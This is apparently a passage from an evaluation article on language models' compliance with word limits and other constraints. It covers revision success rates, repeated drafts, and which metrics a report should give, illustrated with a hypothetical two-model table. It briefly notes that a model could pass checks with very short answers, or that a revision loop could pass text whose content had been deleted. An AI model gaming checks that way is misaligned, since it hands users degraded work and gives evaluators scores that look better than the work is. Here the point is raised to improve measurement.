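| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% | 3.1% | 6.0% | 16.9% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

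The strongest models go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding, but they need several rounds even though the task is essentially to add or cut a stated number of words. Weaker models often never succeed. Model size is a poor predictor of success, since Llama 3.1 8B beats the much larger Qwen3 32B by a wide margin. Better first drafts don't explain Llama's advantage, because its success rate was 43 to 77 percentage points higher than that of other small models when they all revised identical drafts.

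In 84.8% of the failures on exact length, the model repeated at least one earlier draft word for word. Deleting the earlier drafts from the conversation raised the chance that Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B would write something new at the next step by 42 and 49 points, but their final success rose by only 11 and 5 points. Of 144 tasks still unsolved after eight revisions, models solved only 12 by the 32nd.

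A maximum should be easier to reach than an exact count, because a revision that cuts too much still passes. Response A would comply after losing anywhere from 70 words to nearly all 190. A program could therefore approve a revision that had deleted the explanation. The study checked only the word count and the required phrases, so a developer who adds such a loop should compare the quality of the responses before and after revision. The developer should also report the first-draft score separately, because the final score reflects both the model and its word counter.

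### What to report

A minimal report on how well a model handles length limits and other constraints needs a few numbers, because a single number can hide differences that show up in another. For illustration, suppose two models each write 200 responses to requests that have a word limit and four other constraints.

| Measure | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Responses over the word limit | 4% | 20% |
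| Responses that meet every constraint | 60% | 75% |
| Average share of constraints met | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fully compliant responses that a judge prefers to a baseline | 45% | 58% |

Both models have the same fraction score. Model N's violations are concentrated in 50 responses, most of them over the limit, while Model M has the same number of violations across 80 responses and rarely exceeds the limit. Model M is the safer choice for text that must fit on a museum card, but Model N is better if any violation makes a response useless. A report should state the rule for counting words alongside the violation rate, and ideally give a separate rate for each type of constraint.

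The last row is needed because a model could pass many of the checks with very short answers. AlpacaEval-LI allows a similar calculation for length alone. The comparison needs care because the two models comply on different requests. If Model M complies mainly on easy ones, its quality on those is weak evidence of its quality on the rest. Comparing quality only on the requests where both models complied is fairer. Model M's 45% also has a margin of error of about nine points, because it is based on 120 compliant responses.

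The report should name the judge, its version and its prompt, and the same judge should score every model. In ComplexIF, changing the judge moved scores by more than many of the differences between models, so a score of 64% from an unnamed judge can't be compared with other scores. The report should also list the reasoning settings, output limit and number of revisions beside the scores, because comparisons depend on them too.
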